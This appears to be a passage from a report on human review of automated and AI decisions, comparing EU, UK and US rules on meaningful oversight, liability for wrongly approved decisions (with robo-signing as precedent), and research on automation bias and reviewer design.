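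Several of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' examples concern missing information. Software may treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. It may mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late after a dentist appointment. A reviewer can correct these mistakes only if he has access to the missing facts. The regulator warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if he has no room to decide whether more information is relevant.

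Reviewers also need to know the subject and understand broadly how the algorithm reaches its results. Few people know both in a specialised field such as medicine, so the draft suggests that a team could share the work. A doctor might judge the patient's case while a colleague judges whether the software is reliable for similar patients.

Under the Dutch draft, formal authority is not enough if the reviewer can't easily use it. In one example, a manager receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has told her how to change the record. Another reviewer may know how to overrule the software but expect severe punishment if he does so and turns out to be wrong.

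The draft sets no minimum time per case, because simple checks take less time than complicated ones. It treats daily targets as a warning sign. It also quotes Wagner's research on content moderators who had a few seconds per post, low pay and little relevant training. Wagner suspected that companies used these moderators partly "to suggest human agency when there is actually very little".

In one example, an intermediary that reviews insurance claims for insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and its human reviewers not to decide in favor of policyholders too often. Even if the reviewers have all the time, training and documents they need, they can't judge freely, because their employer has already told them roughly what the results should look like.

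Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens stresses that people can be more biased than an algorithm and that its guide isn't a checklist. This flexibility makes sense, since a reviewer of parking fines doesn't need the same conditions as a reviewer of cancer scans, but it leaves a client unsure whether its arrangement would satisfy a court. The Manila reviewer's checks probably wouldn't count as meaningful under this guidance however much time he had, because he can't get the documents he needs to release a payment.

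### Article 22A in the United Kingdom

The plumber lives in Leeds, so UK law applies to her bank. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count.

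The new law also lets companies in the UK make most significant decisions automatically, although strict limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Companies that do this must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

If the review in Manila is a formality and the block counts as a significant decision, the bank may therefore have acted lawfully as long as it provides these safeguards. But it may not have set them up, because it records every block as a human decision. The plumber got her money by ringing the bank and emailing an invoice, which is roughly what the safeguards are for. A customer who didn't know she could object would have waited longer. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

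### EU rules on AI, platform work and moderation

Article 22 applies to any automated processing, including Uber's fixed rules. The EU's AI Act covers only systems that count as AI, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, managing workers and scoring credit. Software for detecting financial fraud falls outside the credit category, so a bank in Dublin using the same fraud model might not have these duties.

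Article 14 of the Act applies mainly to the companies that develop the systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were postponed and now start in December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

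For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two independent checks can catch more errors than one. But Uber also required two people, so a second reviewer adds little if neither can show how they reached their decision.

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals with Uber's situation more directly. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Once they do, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and these people must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems. The worker can ask for a review of the decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

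The directive also protects overseers from dismissal and other punishment for doing this job. No other rule discussed here offers reviewers such clear protection. It may protect a contractor's staff less well, because a platform that dislikes their decisions can move the contract to another supplier, and the reviewers then lose their work without the platform dismissing anyone.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act places a lighter duty on online platforms. The first moderation decision can be fully automated, but if a user complains about it, the platform must handle the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. A duty to supervise is also weaker than a duty to decide, because one qualified person could supervise thousands of complaints without reading most of them. A regulator would have to judge whether that left any meaningful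 human role in each complaint.

### American rules

California's privacy regulations use a definition much like Europe's. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, must give people notice and usually a way to opt out. The rules don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved, which means that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who sees only a score would have trouble meeting the second condition.

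Some states have special rules for health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue to deny treatment as medically unnecessary. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

Requiring reviewers to be licensed would do little on its own to prevent rubber-stamping, because the people who allegedly signed off Cigna's denials in 1.2 seconds were doctors. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, addresses this more directly by requiring an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. But the law sets no minimum review time, so an investigator would need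 records of what the doctor read to check compliance.

The table compares what these rules and guides require. "No" means the provision has no specific requirement on that point, though another law may have one.

| Rule or guide | Competence | Authority | Time | Information | Contractors or location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR Article 22**, as regulators interpret it | Competent to change the decision | Can change the decision | No | All relevant data | No |
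| **Dutch draft guidance** | Knows the subject and broadly how the algorithm works | Can overrule it in practice | Enough for the decision | The algorithm's data, and more where relevant | Example of claims review for insurers |
| **UK Article 22A** | No | No | No | No | No, but ICO guidance covers outsourced review |
| **AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | Competence and training | Can disregard or reverse output | No, only "necessary support" | System's limits and how to interpret output | No |
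| **Platform Work Directive** | Competence and training | Can override, with protection from dismissal | No, only enough staff | No | No |
| **Digital Services Act, Article 20(6)** | Appropriately qualified | No | No | No | Refers to "staff" |
| **California privacy rules** | Can interpret the output | Can change the decision | No | Output and other relevant information | No |
| **California SB 1120** | Licensed and clinically competent | Makes the decision | No | Patient's history and circumstances | Covers insurers that work through another firm |

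None of them sets a minimum review time. A universal minimum would be hard to justify, but a regulator could ask each client to show how it chose its own. The bank in the plumber's case would then have to explain why 4.8 minutes was enough before it lowered the threshold and why 2.4 minutes was enough afterwards.

### Contractors and offices abroad

None of the rules in the table bars outsourced review. The GDPR lets a company use a contractor to handle personal data under a written contract and on the company's instructions, but the company remains responsible for whether the decision is lawful. The Digital Services Act uses the word "staff" for the people who supervise complaints, but doesn't define it to mean the platform's own employees.

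Some laws limit who can make a particular decision. Queensland requires an authorised officer to adjudicate camera offences, so an outside firm's first check can't replace the officer's. A medical licensing rule excludes most of the people a contractor might hire, though it doesn't stop the contractor from hiring licensed doctors.

Outsourcing can still make the ordinary tests harder to meet. The bank may tell a regulator that its reviewers can release any payment, while the contractor tells the reviewers never to release one without documents. The bank would be relying on authority the reviewers don't have, and it might not know this unless it read the contractor's instructions or spoke to the reviewers without their managers present. If the bank wrote the rule itself, it would have little reason to blame the contractor.

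A decision remains subject to these laws when its review moves abroad. The GDPR applies to the activities of a company's offices in the EU wherever the company processes the data, and the AI Act can apply to foreign organisations if people in the EU use the system's output. The tests in the table apply equally to reviewers in Manila and Amsterdam. Separate rules govern transfers of personal data. Some states also restrict where particular kinds of work can be done, as would some proposed laws.

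### Evidence that reviewers catch errors

No rule in the table requires a client to measure what share of the system's errors its reviewers catch, though some come fairly close. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions on workers at least every two years. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically to improve accuracy. The AI Act requires developers to state how accurate a high-risk system is.

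Guidance on human review is more demanding than legislation. The ICO expects organisations to set a tolerable error rate. The EDPS's standard is that review must improve decisions, and nobody can show that it does without some measure of errors. But a court deciding an Article 22 case doesn't have to adopt the EDPS's standard, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal didn't apply such a test to Uber.

The examples missing from Uber's defence would mostly have shown that reviewers sometimes changed the outcome. Suppose a platform's software flags 2,000 drivers for fraud, 400 of them wrongly, and the platform shows a court that its reviewers phoned some drivers and cleared 40. Those 40 conversations would be good evidence of human involvement, but if all 40 drivers were innocent, the reviewers would have caught 10 per cent of the software's errors and missed the other 360.

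A platform with very accurate software, by contrast, has few chances to show that its reviewers catch errors. If only two of the 2,000 flags are wrong, even excellent reviewers can rightly clear only two drivers. Seeded errors would give the platform better evidence that its reviewers reject wrong recommendations.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests two practices that could produce similar evidence. Reviewers could decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, so that the organisation can compare the two. The organisation could also add randomly chosen people whom the algorithm hadn't selected to the queue, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they see deserves suspicion. If Uber had added randomly chosen drivers to its fraud reviews, it could have told the court how often the risk team cleared them and how often it cleared the drivers ERAF had flagged. Similar rates of account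 closure in both groups would have been a reason to doubt the reviewers, the software or both.

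## Who answers for a wrong decision that a reviewer approved?

Two months after the plumber in Leeds had her payment blocked, the bank's fraud model links her account to a gang that moves stolen money, because two of her customers paid her from accounts the gang later used. The link is a coincidence, but the model recommends closing the account, the reviewer in Manila approves, and the bank closes it that afternoon. By the time she has a new account elsewhere, she has lost a bathroom job that would have earned her £1,500 and owes £250 in late-payment charges.

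The model's developer, the bank, the contractor and the reviewer all had a part in the wrong decision. The plumber has a contract only with the bank, and that largely determines whom she can make pay.

### Claims against the bank

Under English law, the bank must provide its services with reasonable care and skill. Its terms probably let it close an account at once if it suspects fraud, so the plumber would have to show that a careful bank wouldn't have acted on such weak evidence. If she can, the bank can't defend itself by saying that a contractor did the review, because it owes her that care whoever does the work. For £1,750, she would probably do better to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service than to sue, because the service is free for small businesses and can order the bank to pay.

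Data protection law may give her a second claim. The bank is the "controller", which decides why and how to use customers' data, and the contractor is a "processor", which handles the data on the bank's instructions. Article 82 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept in its own version of the law, lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the rules. A controller involved in the processing has to pay unless it proves it was in no way responsible for what caused the damage. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller can't prove this just by showing that somebody under its authority ignored its instructions.

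A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the law places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Suppose the bank told reviewers to check who had paid the plumber, and the contractor told them to skip that step to save time. She could probably claim the full amount from either company, and whichever paid could recover the other's share. If the bank itself had told reviewers to skip the step, the contractor would have a good defence.

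But a wrong decision doesn't always breach data protection law. The plumber would have to point to something unlawful, such as inaccurate data or a missing safeguard for a solely automated decision, the kind of rule Uber's drivers relied on. A reviewer who weighed accurate but misleading evidence and reached the wrong conclusion may not have broken any such rule.

### The contractor and the reviewer

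The plumber could also try to sue the contractor for negligence. English courts usually award compensation for careless injury or property damage, but they are much more reluctant to do so for purely financial loss. She would generally have to show that the contractor had taken on a responsibility to her, and it had made promises only to the bank. She would also have to show that the carelessness made a difference. If the screen didn't show who had paid her, a careful reviewer might have approved the closure too.

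She would face the same problems if she sued the reviewer himself. If she overcame them, his employer would normally be liable for what he did at work, and would have more money.

The bank and the contractor can divide the cost with an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued in June 2023, advises banks to consider whether any limit on the contractor's liability is in proportion to what the bank could lose. For example, a contractor's indemnity might be capped at £400,000, a year's fees. If its reviewers wrongly close 2,000 accounts and the bank pays each customer £1,750, the bank bears £3.1 million of the £3.5 million total. If the reviewers were following the bank's own rule, the contractor may owe nothing. The bank has to pay the plumber whether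 or not it recovers the money from the contractor.

### The AI developer

The developer sold its model to the bank and promised the plumber nothing, so the same rule about financial loss would be an obstacle to a negligence claim against the developer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but in 2025 it decided to withdraw the proposal.

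The European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treat software as a product and don't require the injured person to prove carelessness. They apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data, but exclude property and data used only for work. The rules don't apply in Leeds, and they wouldn't help a plumber in Dublin with a closed account either, because lost income counts only if it results from one of these harms.

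The directive matters more when a wrong recommendation injures somebody. Suppose a hospital's software marks a scan as clear, a contractor's radiologist approves the result, and a patient's cancer goes untreated. The patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the developer doesn't comply. The developer can't pay the patient less on the grounds that the radiologist should have noticed the tumour, because Article 13 rules out reductions for a third party's act or omission. A contract can't protect the developer from the patient's claim either, but the developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital or the contractor under national law.

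The developer and the client can also be the same company. A hospital that builds software for its own use counts as the manufacturer. Remote assistance may be harder to classify. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and a court might have to decide whether that covers people who answer a driverless car's questions. This question would arise if a wrong answer like the one in Austin led to an injury in the EU.

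### Outsourcing a task without the responsibility

Banking supervisors let a bank outsource a task but hold it responsible as if its own staff had done the work. Under US guidance, a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and obey the law.

European rules are similar. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps financial firms fully responsible for their legal obligations when they buy technology services. That covers the fraud model more clearly than the people in Manila. For other outsourced work, the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines apply the same principle, and in 2025 the authority proposed broader guidelines to replace them. An EU regulation against money laundering, which applies from July 2027, will go further and generally forbid firms to outsource certain decisions, including whether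 to take on a customer.

Under the rule, the supervisor doesn't have to work out whether the reviewer, his manager or the bank's policy team made the mistake. New York's financial regulator took this approach with Coinbase, whose settlement covered faulty reviews by its contractors among other failures, according to White & Case.

The American guidance also describes steps a bank should take before anything goes wrong, such as avoiding targets that encourage speed or volume without regard for accuracy. Contracts generally provide for independent audits of the contractor and its relevant subcontractors, and for important services they should give regulators access to the documents. The bank's Manila contract, which pays by the case, would deserve close scrutiny under this guidance. But the guidance mostly lists things that banks "typically" consider, and leaves each bank to decide how much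 its own contracts need.

Under this rule, the bank is responsible to the supervisor, so a fine would normally go to the state and the plumber would still have to make her own claim.

### Robo-signing

The best-known precedent for careless approval on this scale comes from American home foreclosures and didn't involve AI. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take the home of somebody who has stopped paying the mortgage. It can win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement from a person who has checked the records. Lenders also need documents that show who owns the loan. When the housing market collapsed in the late 2000s, companies needed huge numbers of both kinds of document, and many of the people who signed them hadn't read them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

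One of the companies was DocX, a contractor in Georgia that prepared and signed documents for mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures for loan owners. The clients had authorised particular DocX employees to sign. According to the Justice Department's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*, other employees forged those people's signatures, and DocX hired cheap temporary workers to sign too. Some signed thousands of documents a day. A person signing even 2,000 in eight hours would have about 14 seconds for each.

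Between 2003 and 2009, DocX filed more than a million fraudulent documents and took in about $60 million. Its chief executive, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, and a federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison in 2013. A Michigan judge gave her at least 40 months for racketeering, according to National Mortgage News' *Ex-DocX President Gets at Least 40 Months in Robo-Sign Case*. She also agreed to plead guilty to forgery and perjury in Missouri, with a sentence of two to three years (National Mortgage Professional, *Former DocX President Faces Jail Time in Robo-Signing Probe*, 2012).

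DocX's parent company, Lender Processing Services (LPS), paid $35 million and avoided prosecution. The Justice Department's *Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. to Pay $35 Million* explains that LPS had investigated and reported the fraud itself, and that Brown and others had hidden it from LPS's senior managers, its auditors and DocX's clients. A client relying on the signatures would have seen nothing wrong with them.

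Jeffrey Stephan signed documents in his own name for GMAC Mortgage, which serviced Nicolle Bradbury's home loan in Maine. The loan belonged to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages. In June 2010, while Fannie Mae was trying to foreclose on Bradbury's home, her lawyer questioned Stephan under oath. The transcript, the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), describes a job much like an AI reviewer's. A team of 14 prepared the documents and brought them to him, about 400 a day. He compared the amounts owed with the figures on his computer, checked the borrower's name and signed. He didn't read the other paragraphs or look at the attachments.

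Stephan estimated that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, so either most of them were much simpler or his estimate was badly wrong. Piece rates can't explain what he did, because his pay didn't depend on how many documents he signed. He had learned the job from a colleague in three days and believed he was following GMAC's procedures.

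Reading the Bradbury affidavit would have revealed problems. It said that GMAC had transferred the mortgage to Fannie Mae in September 2007, yet a month later GMAC signed a change to the loan as the mortgage's owner, and nobody had attached that change. A dissenting judge pointed this out when the case reached Maine's highest court (Cetient's *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*).

ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that banks insisted they hadn't wrongly evicted anybody. An unread affidavit can be true, and most of these borrowers had probably missed payments. But the courts were relying on a check that hadn't taken place, so they couldn't tell which affidavits were wrong.

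In 2012 the five largest servicers, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* divides this into $20 billion of help for borrowers, such as debt reduction, and $5 billion in cash, about $1.5 billion of which was for people who had lost their homes. The settlement covered many abuses besides robo-signing. It required servicers to oversee their outside vendors strictly and left borrowers free to sue.

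Regulators separately ordered 16 servicers to hire consultants to review foreclosure files and identify borrowers the servicers had harmed. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2013 that complexity, vague guidance and limited monitoring had hindered the reviews. That year the regulators stopped the reviews at all but one servicer and instead had the companies pay about 4.4 million borrowers a total of $3.9 billion, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014).

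The payments average about $890 per borrower, but more than half of the borrowers were due to get $300 (American Banker's *OCC Offers Update on Compliance with Foreclosure Settlement*). The payments didn't depend on proof that a servicer had harmed that borrower. Someone who had wrongly lost a home could therefore receive far too little, while others received money for errors that had cost them nothing.

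### Blaming the person who approved

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Robo-signing was an extreme case, because people relied on each other's checks in a circle. Stephan trusted outside lawyers to make sure the affidavits were accurate, and the lawyers gave courts affidavits that he had sworn were accurate. A signer at Chase testified to "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". A signer at OneWest Bank spent no more than 30 seconds on each document because she relied on LPS to check them.

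Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they had contributed and whether they had acted out of ignorance or under compulsion, and he rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. On that view, the reviewer in Manila is partly responsible for the plumber's closed account if he ignored evidence he could have opened. He isn't responsible for overlooking evidence his screen never showed, but the people who designed the screen may be responsible for leaving it out.

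The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the wrong person tends to get the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the operators got much of the blame although a light on their control panel had led them to think that an open valve was closed.

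Ben Wagner's paper *Liable, but Not in Control?* made a related argument the same year. He warned that people may carry the liability for decisions they hardly influence. Wagner, whose research on content moderators the Dutch data protection authority quotes, also looked at drivers of partly automated cars and border police who check air passengers. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which software takes over much of the thinking but accountability does not shift to match.

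For outsourced reviewers, Elish's argument seems stronger than Wagner's if "liable" means having to pay damages. The plumber would have little chance of winning damages from the reviewer in Manila, and little reason to try. But the contractor can dismiss the reviewer, and the bank can tell the plumber that "human error" closed her account without changing its own rule. Wagner's warning fits licensed professionals better. A doctor who signs whatever the software recommends can face a malpractice claim or lose her licence, even if her employer gave her no time to read what she was signing.

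Defenders of human review can reply that a named approver at least creates a record and gives others somebody to question. The Bradbury case supports them. Bradbury's lawyer, Thomas Cox, a retired volunteer, became suspicious when he saw Stephan's name on several documents. The ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered ‘Robo-Signer,’ Halting Foreclosures in 23 States* reports that his questions helped to halt foreclosures in those states. He would have had a harder time finding out that nobody had read the affidavits if a computer had produced them without a name.

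But the same signature had misled the court until Cox asked about it. At DocX, the person whose name was signed might never have touched the document. Questioning Stephan did much more good than punishing him would have, because he described a procedure his employer had taught him. If GMAC had simply replaced him, his successor could have signed the next 400 documents the same way. Reuters found in 2011 that at least six people already known as robo-signers were still signing thousands of mortgage documents.

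The court ordered Fannie Mae, the client, to pay the legal costs Bradbury had run up in exposing the affidavit, but declined to hold GMAC in contempt. Maine's highest court upheld that refusal (Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*). The dissenting judge thought this too lenient because a Florida court had penalised GMAC for the same practices in 2006 and they had continued. A client that pays one homeowner's legal costs after signing thousands of affidavits may regard the bill as a normal business expense.

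### When the reviewer is abroad

Cox questioned Stephan at a law office in Pennsylvania for a case in Maine. The plumber's lawyer would find it much harder to question a reviewer in Manila. An English court can't force him to attend. It can ask a Philippine court to take his evidence, which may take months, or hear him by video if he is willing. By then he may work elsewhere, and he probably won't remember the case. Stephan had no memory of signing the Bradbury affidavit ten months earlier, and a reviewer with 100 cases a shift would handle about 20,000 in that time.

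The log is therefore likely to be more useful than the reviewer, and the plumber can try to get it without going abroad. She can ask the bank for her personal data, including data the contractor holds on the bank's behalf, although the bank may withhold some of it to protect a fraud investigation. If she sues, English disclosure rules cover documents that the bank has a right to inspect, so an audit clause in its contract with the contractor can also help her. But when that contract ends, the contractor must return or delete the personal data, and if the bank chooses deletion without keeping a copy, it may never be able to show what the reviewer saw.

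A judgment against the bank is easy to enforce because the bank has money in Britain. The bank would have more trouble recovering its losses from the contractor. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators advise banks to agree on one country's law and courts, and warn that a foreign court may still interpret the contract. In the Philippines, a foreign judgment against a company is only presumptive evidence of the debt, so the bank would have to bring a new case there. An arbitration award is usually easier to enforce, because Britain and the Philippines both belong to the New York Convention on such awards. If the contract allows it, the bank could also deduct its losses from any money it still owes the contractor.

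Reviewers who report problems are the hardest to protect. British law protects workers who disclose wrongdoing, but it would rarely cover someone hired by a Philippine company to work in Manila. The EU's whistleblower directive expressly covers people who work for contractors and suppliers. Even so, a reviewer dismissed in Manila would struggle to enforce it against an employer with no office in Europe.

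The bank could let reviewers report to it directly and forbid the contractor to retaliate. That might work for a complaint about the contractor, such as that it told reviewers to skip a check. It is less reassuring if the complaint is about the bank's own rule, given what happened to the Nairobi workers. A reviewer could instead write to Britain's financial regulators, who could investigate the bank but couldn't order a company in Manila to rehire him.

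## What makes a review step catch errors?

The bank would have owed the plumber nothing if someone had noticed in time that her link to the gang was a coincidence. It could have improved its chances of catching the mistake at several points, from choosing which cases to send to Manila to checking the reviews that came back. Most of the evidence on each remedy comes from one or two kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so the bank would have to test any remedy on its own cases.

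### Choosing which cases people see

Reviewers help most where the AI is likely to be wrong and a person is likely to do better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried to find those cases in an experiment at Google DeepMind. An AI checker searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching answers as a measure of its confidence. The checker judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 per cent for people recruited online, who decided by majority vote.

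People were correct on 71.3 per cent of the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or answer. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its answer, explanation and confidence.

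Sending people fewer cases also saves a lot of work. Each person rated about 25 sentences an hour, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. At that rate, reviewing 280 sentences would take about 61 hours of work, while reviewing all 1,918 would take about 420.

The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong about 236 sentences, but only 111 of these were among the 280 that people would have reviewed. It made the other 125 mistakes with more confidence, so nobody would have checked them. The researchers also chose a cut-off from among those that worked best on the same sentences, which may slightly overstate the result. As people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them worse. A client would therefore have to repeat the test as its reviewers and its model change.

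Setting a cut-off takes work too, because the client doesn't know how far to trust the AI's confidence until experts have judged a sample of its answers. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses statistics to work out how many expert evaluations an organisation needs before it can safely release some answers without review.

### A judgement before the recommendation

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation can't anchor on it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which such "forcing" steps reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias. The steps did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. Requiring an independent assessment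 also failed to improve oversight in the medical experiment described earlier.

According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, and too much friction can make them perform worse. If a first judgement took the reviewer in Manila 30 seconds per case, he would have 50 minutes less per shift for reading, unless the bank hired more people. The bank could instead require a first judgement only for account closures and a random sample of payments. Ghanem also recommends some practice without the AI, so that reviewers don't lose the ability to judge a case themselves.

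Training can also help. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards.

### Reasons for approving

On its form, the Home Office asked officials to explain rejections but not approvals. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a similar imbalance in *Bias in the Loop*. They had 2,784 people in the United States check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Some had to correct any error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions.

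This is a good reason to make rejecting a recommendation as quick as approving it. The bank could also require a reason for both, but Beck and colleagues didn't test that. The closest evidence is an earlier study, described in *An Experimental Comparison*, in which people relied on the AI less when they had to consider why it might be wrong. But at 20 seconds each, writing 10,000 reasons would take about 56 hours, and since nearly all would explain approvals, reviewers would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

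Making the AI's recommendations easier to check may help reviewers catch more errors. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For the bank, that might mean showing the supplier's company record next to the payment so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

Participants' attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of their performance in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. But for some participants, at least 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than the bank's reviewers see. In a queue where 98 per cent of recommendations are correct, hiring sceptics could create more errors, by overriding correct recommendations, than it prevents.

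### Limits on caseload

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on review as a simple inequality:

number of cases × time each case needs ≤ reviewers' total time

The bank's 20 reviewers have no time to spare. If the bank lowers its threshold and doubles the number of held payments, it has to hire 20 more reviewers, leave some payments unreviewed, or accept worse reviews of all of them.

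The best evidence that less time makes real reviewers more lenient comes from patent offices, where reviewers weren't checking an AI. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. In a pathology experiment with AI advice, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though the experiment may have had too few instances to detect a change. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse.

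Hiring more reviewers may not help for long if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the total review time needed grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. The model covers fields such as patents, where anyone can submit as much as they like. The bank has more control because it can raise its threshold and hold fewer payments, though some frauds would then go through.

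A caseload limit also needs a rule for handling cases beyond the limit, because cancelling payments that wait too long would protect reviewers but harm customers.

### Authority to stop or escalate

Suppose the reviewer in Manila notices that the model has blocked thirty tradespeople in one evening. If he has enough authority over his own cases, he can release the ones he sees. To help the others, he needs to reach someone at that hour who can switch off the part of the model causing the blocks. Switching it off lets some fraud through, so the bank might let a shift supervisor suspend that part for an hour while the fraud desk decides.

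Regulators want reviewers to be able to use their authority without fear of punishment. Ghanem argues that an organisation shouldn't count someone as oversight if they lack the competence, information or time to do the job.

Being allowed to override a tool doesn't by itself make people good at judging when to do so. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. But it also mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors. Both groups were free to disagree with the tool, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps what else they knew about each case.

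### A second check by the client

A second reviewer can work in sequence, knowing the first reviewer's decision, or in parallel, without knowing it. The EDPS notes that parallel review avoids bias from the first judgement. Sequential review is cheaper if the client checks only some decisions, as in Queensland, where officers see only the photographs the outside firm forwards.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches 60 per cent and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent. If 30 per cent of the errors are invisible on the screen they both use, and their misses are otherwise unrelated, two reviewers who each still catch 60 per cent overall will together catch only about 69 per cent. The second reviewer then adds 9 percentage points instead of 24, at the same cost.

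The client should therefore give its own checkers something the contractor's staff lack, such as the customer's phone number. Checking every case this way would cost more than the original review, so most clients will check a sample. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the AI's confidence is low.

### Contract terms

If the bank paid for hours instead of closed cases, the contractor would have no reason to hurry. But it would also lose nothing when reviewers sat idle, so the bank has to pay for results as well as time.

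It could test reviewers with both wrong and correct recommendations and base a bonus on a single score. Using the letters from earlier, where d is the catch rate, f the false override rate and e the AI's error rate:

score = d − f × (1 − e) / e

The score is positive only when reviewers remove more errors than they add. If 2 per cent of the AI's recommendations are wrong, the bank multiplies the false override rate by 49. A team that approves everything scores zero, and one that rejects everything scores −48. A team that catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 0.1 per cent of correct recommendations scores 0.55. If it wrongly rejects 2 per cent instead, it scores −0.38 and gets no bonus.

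The weakness of this scheme is that one unlucky case can lower a team's score sharply. A team that wrongly rejects one of 300 correct test cases loses 0.16 of its score. The bank would have to base the bonus on several months of results and use many more correct test cases than wrong ones.

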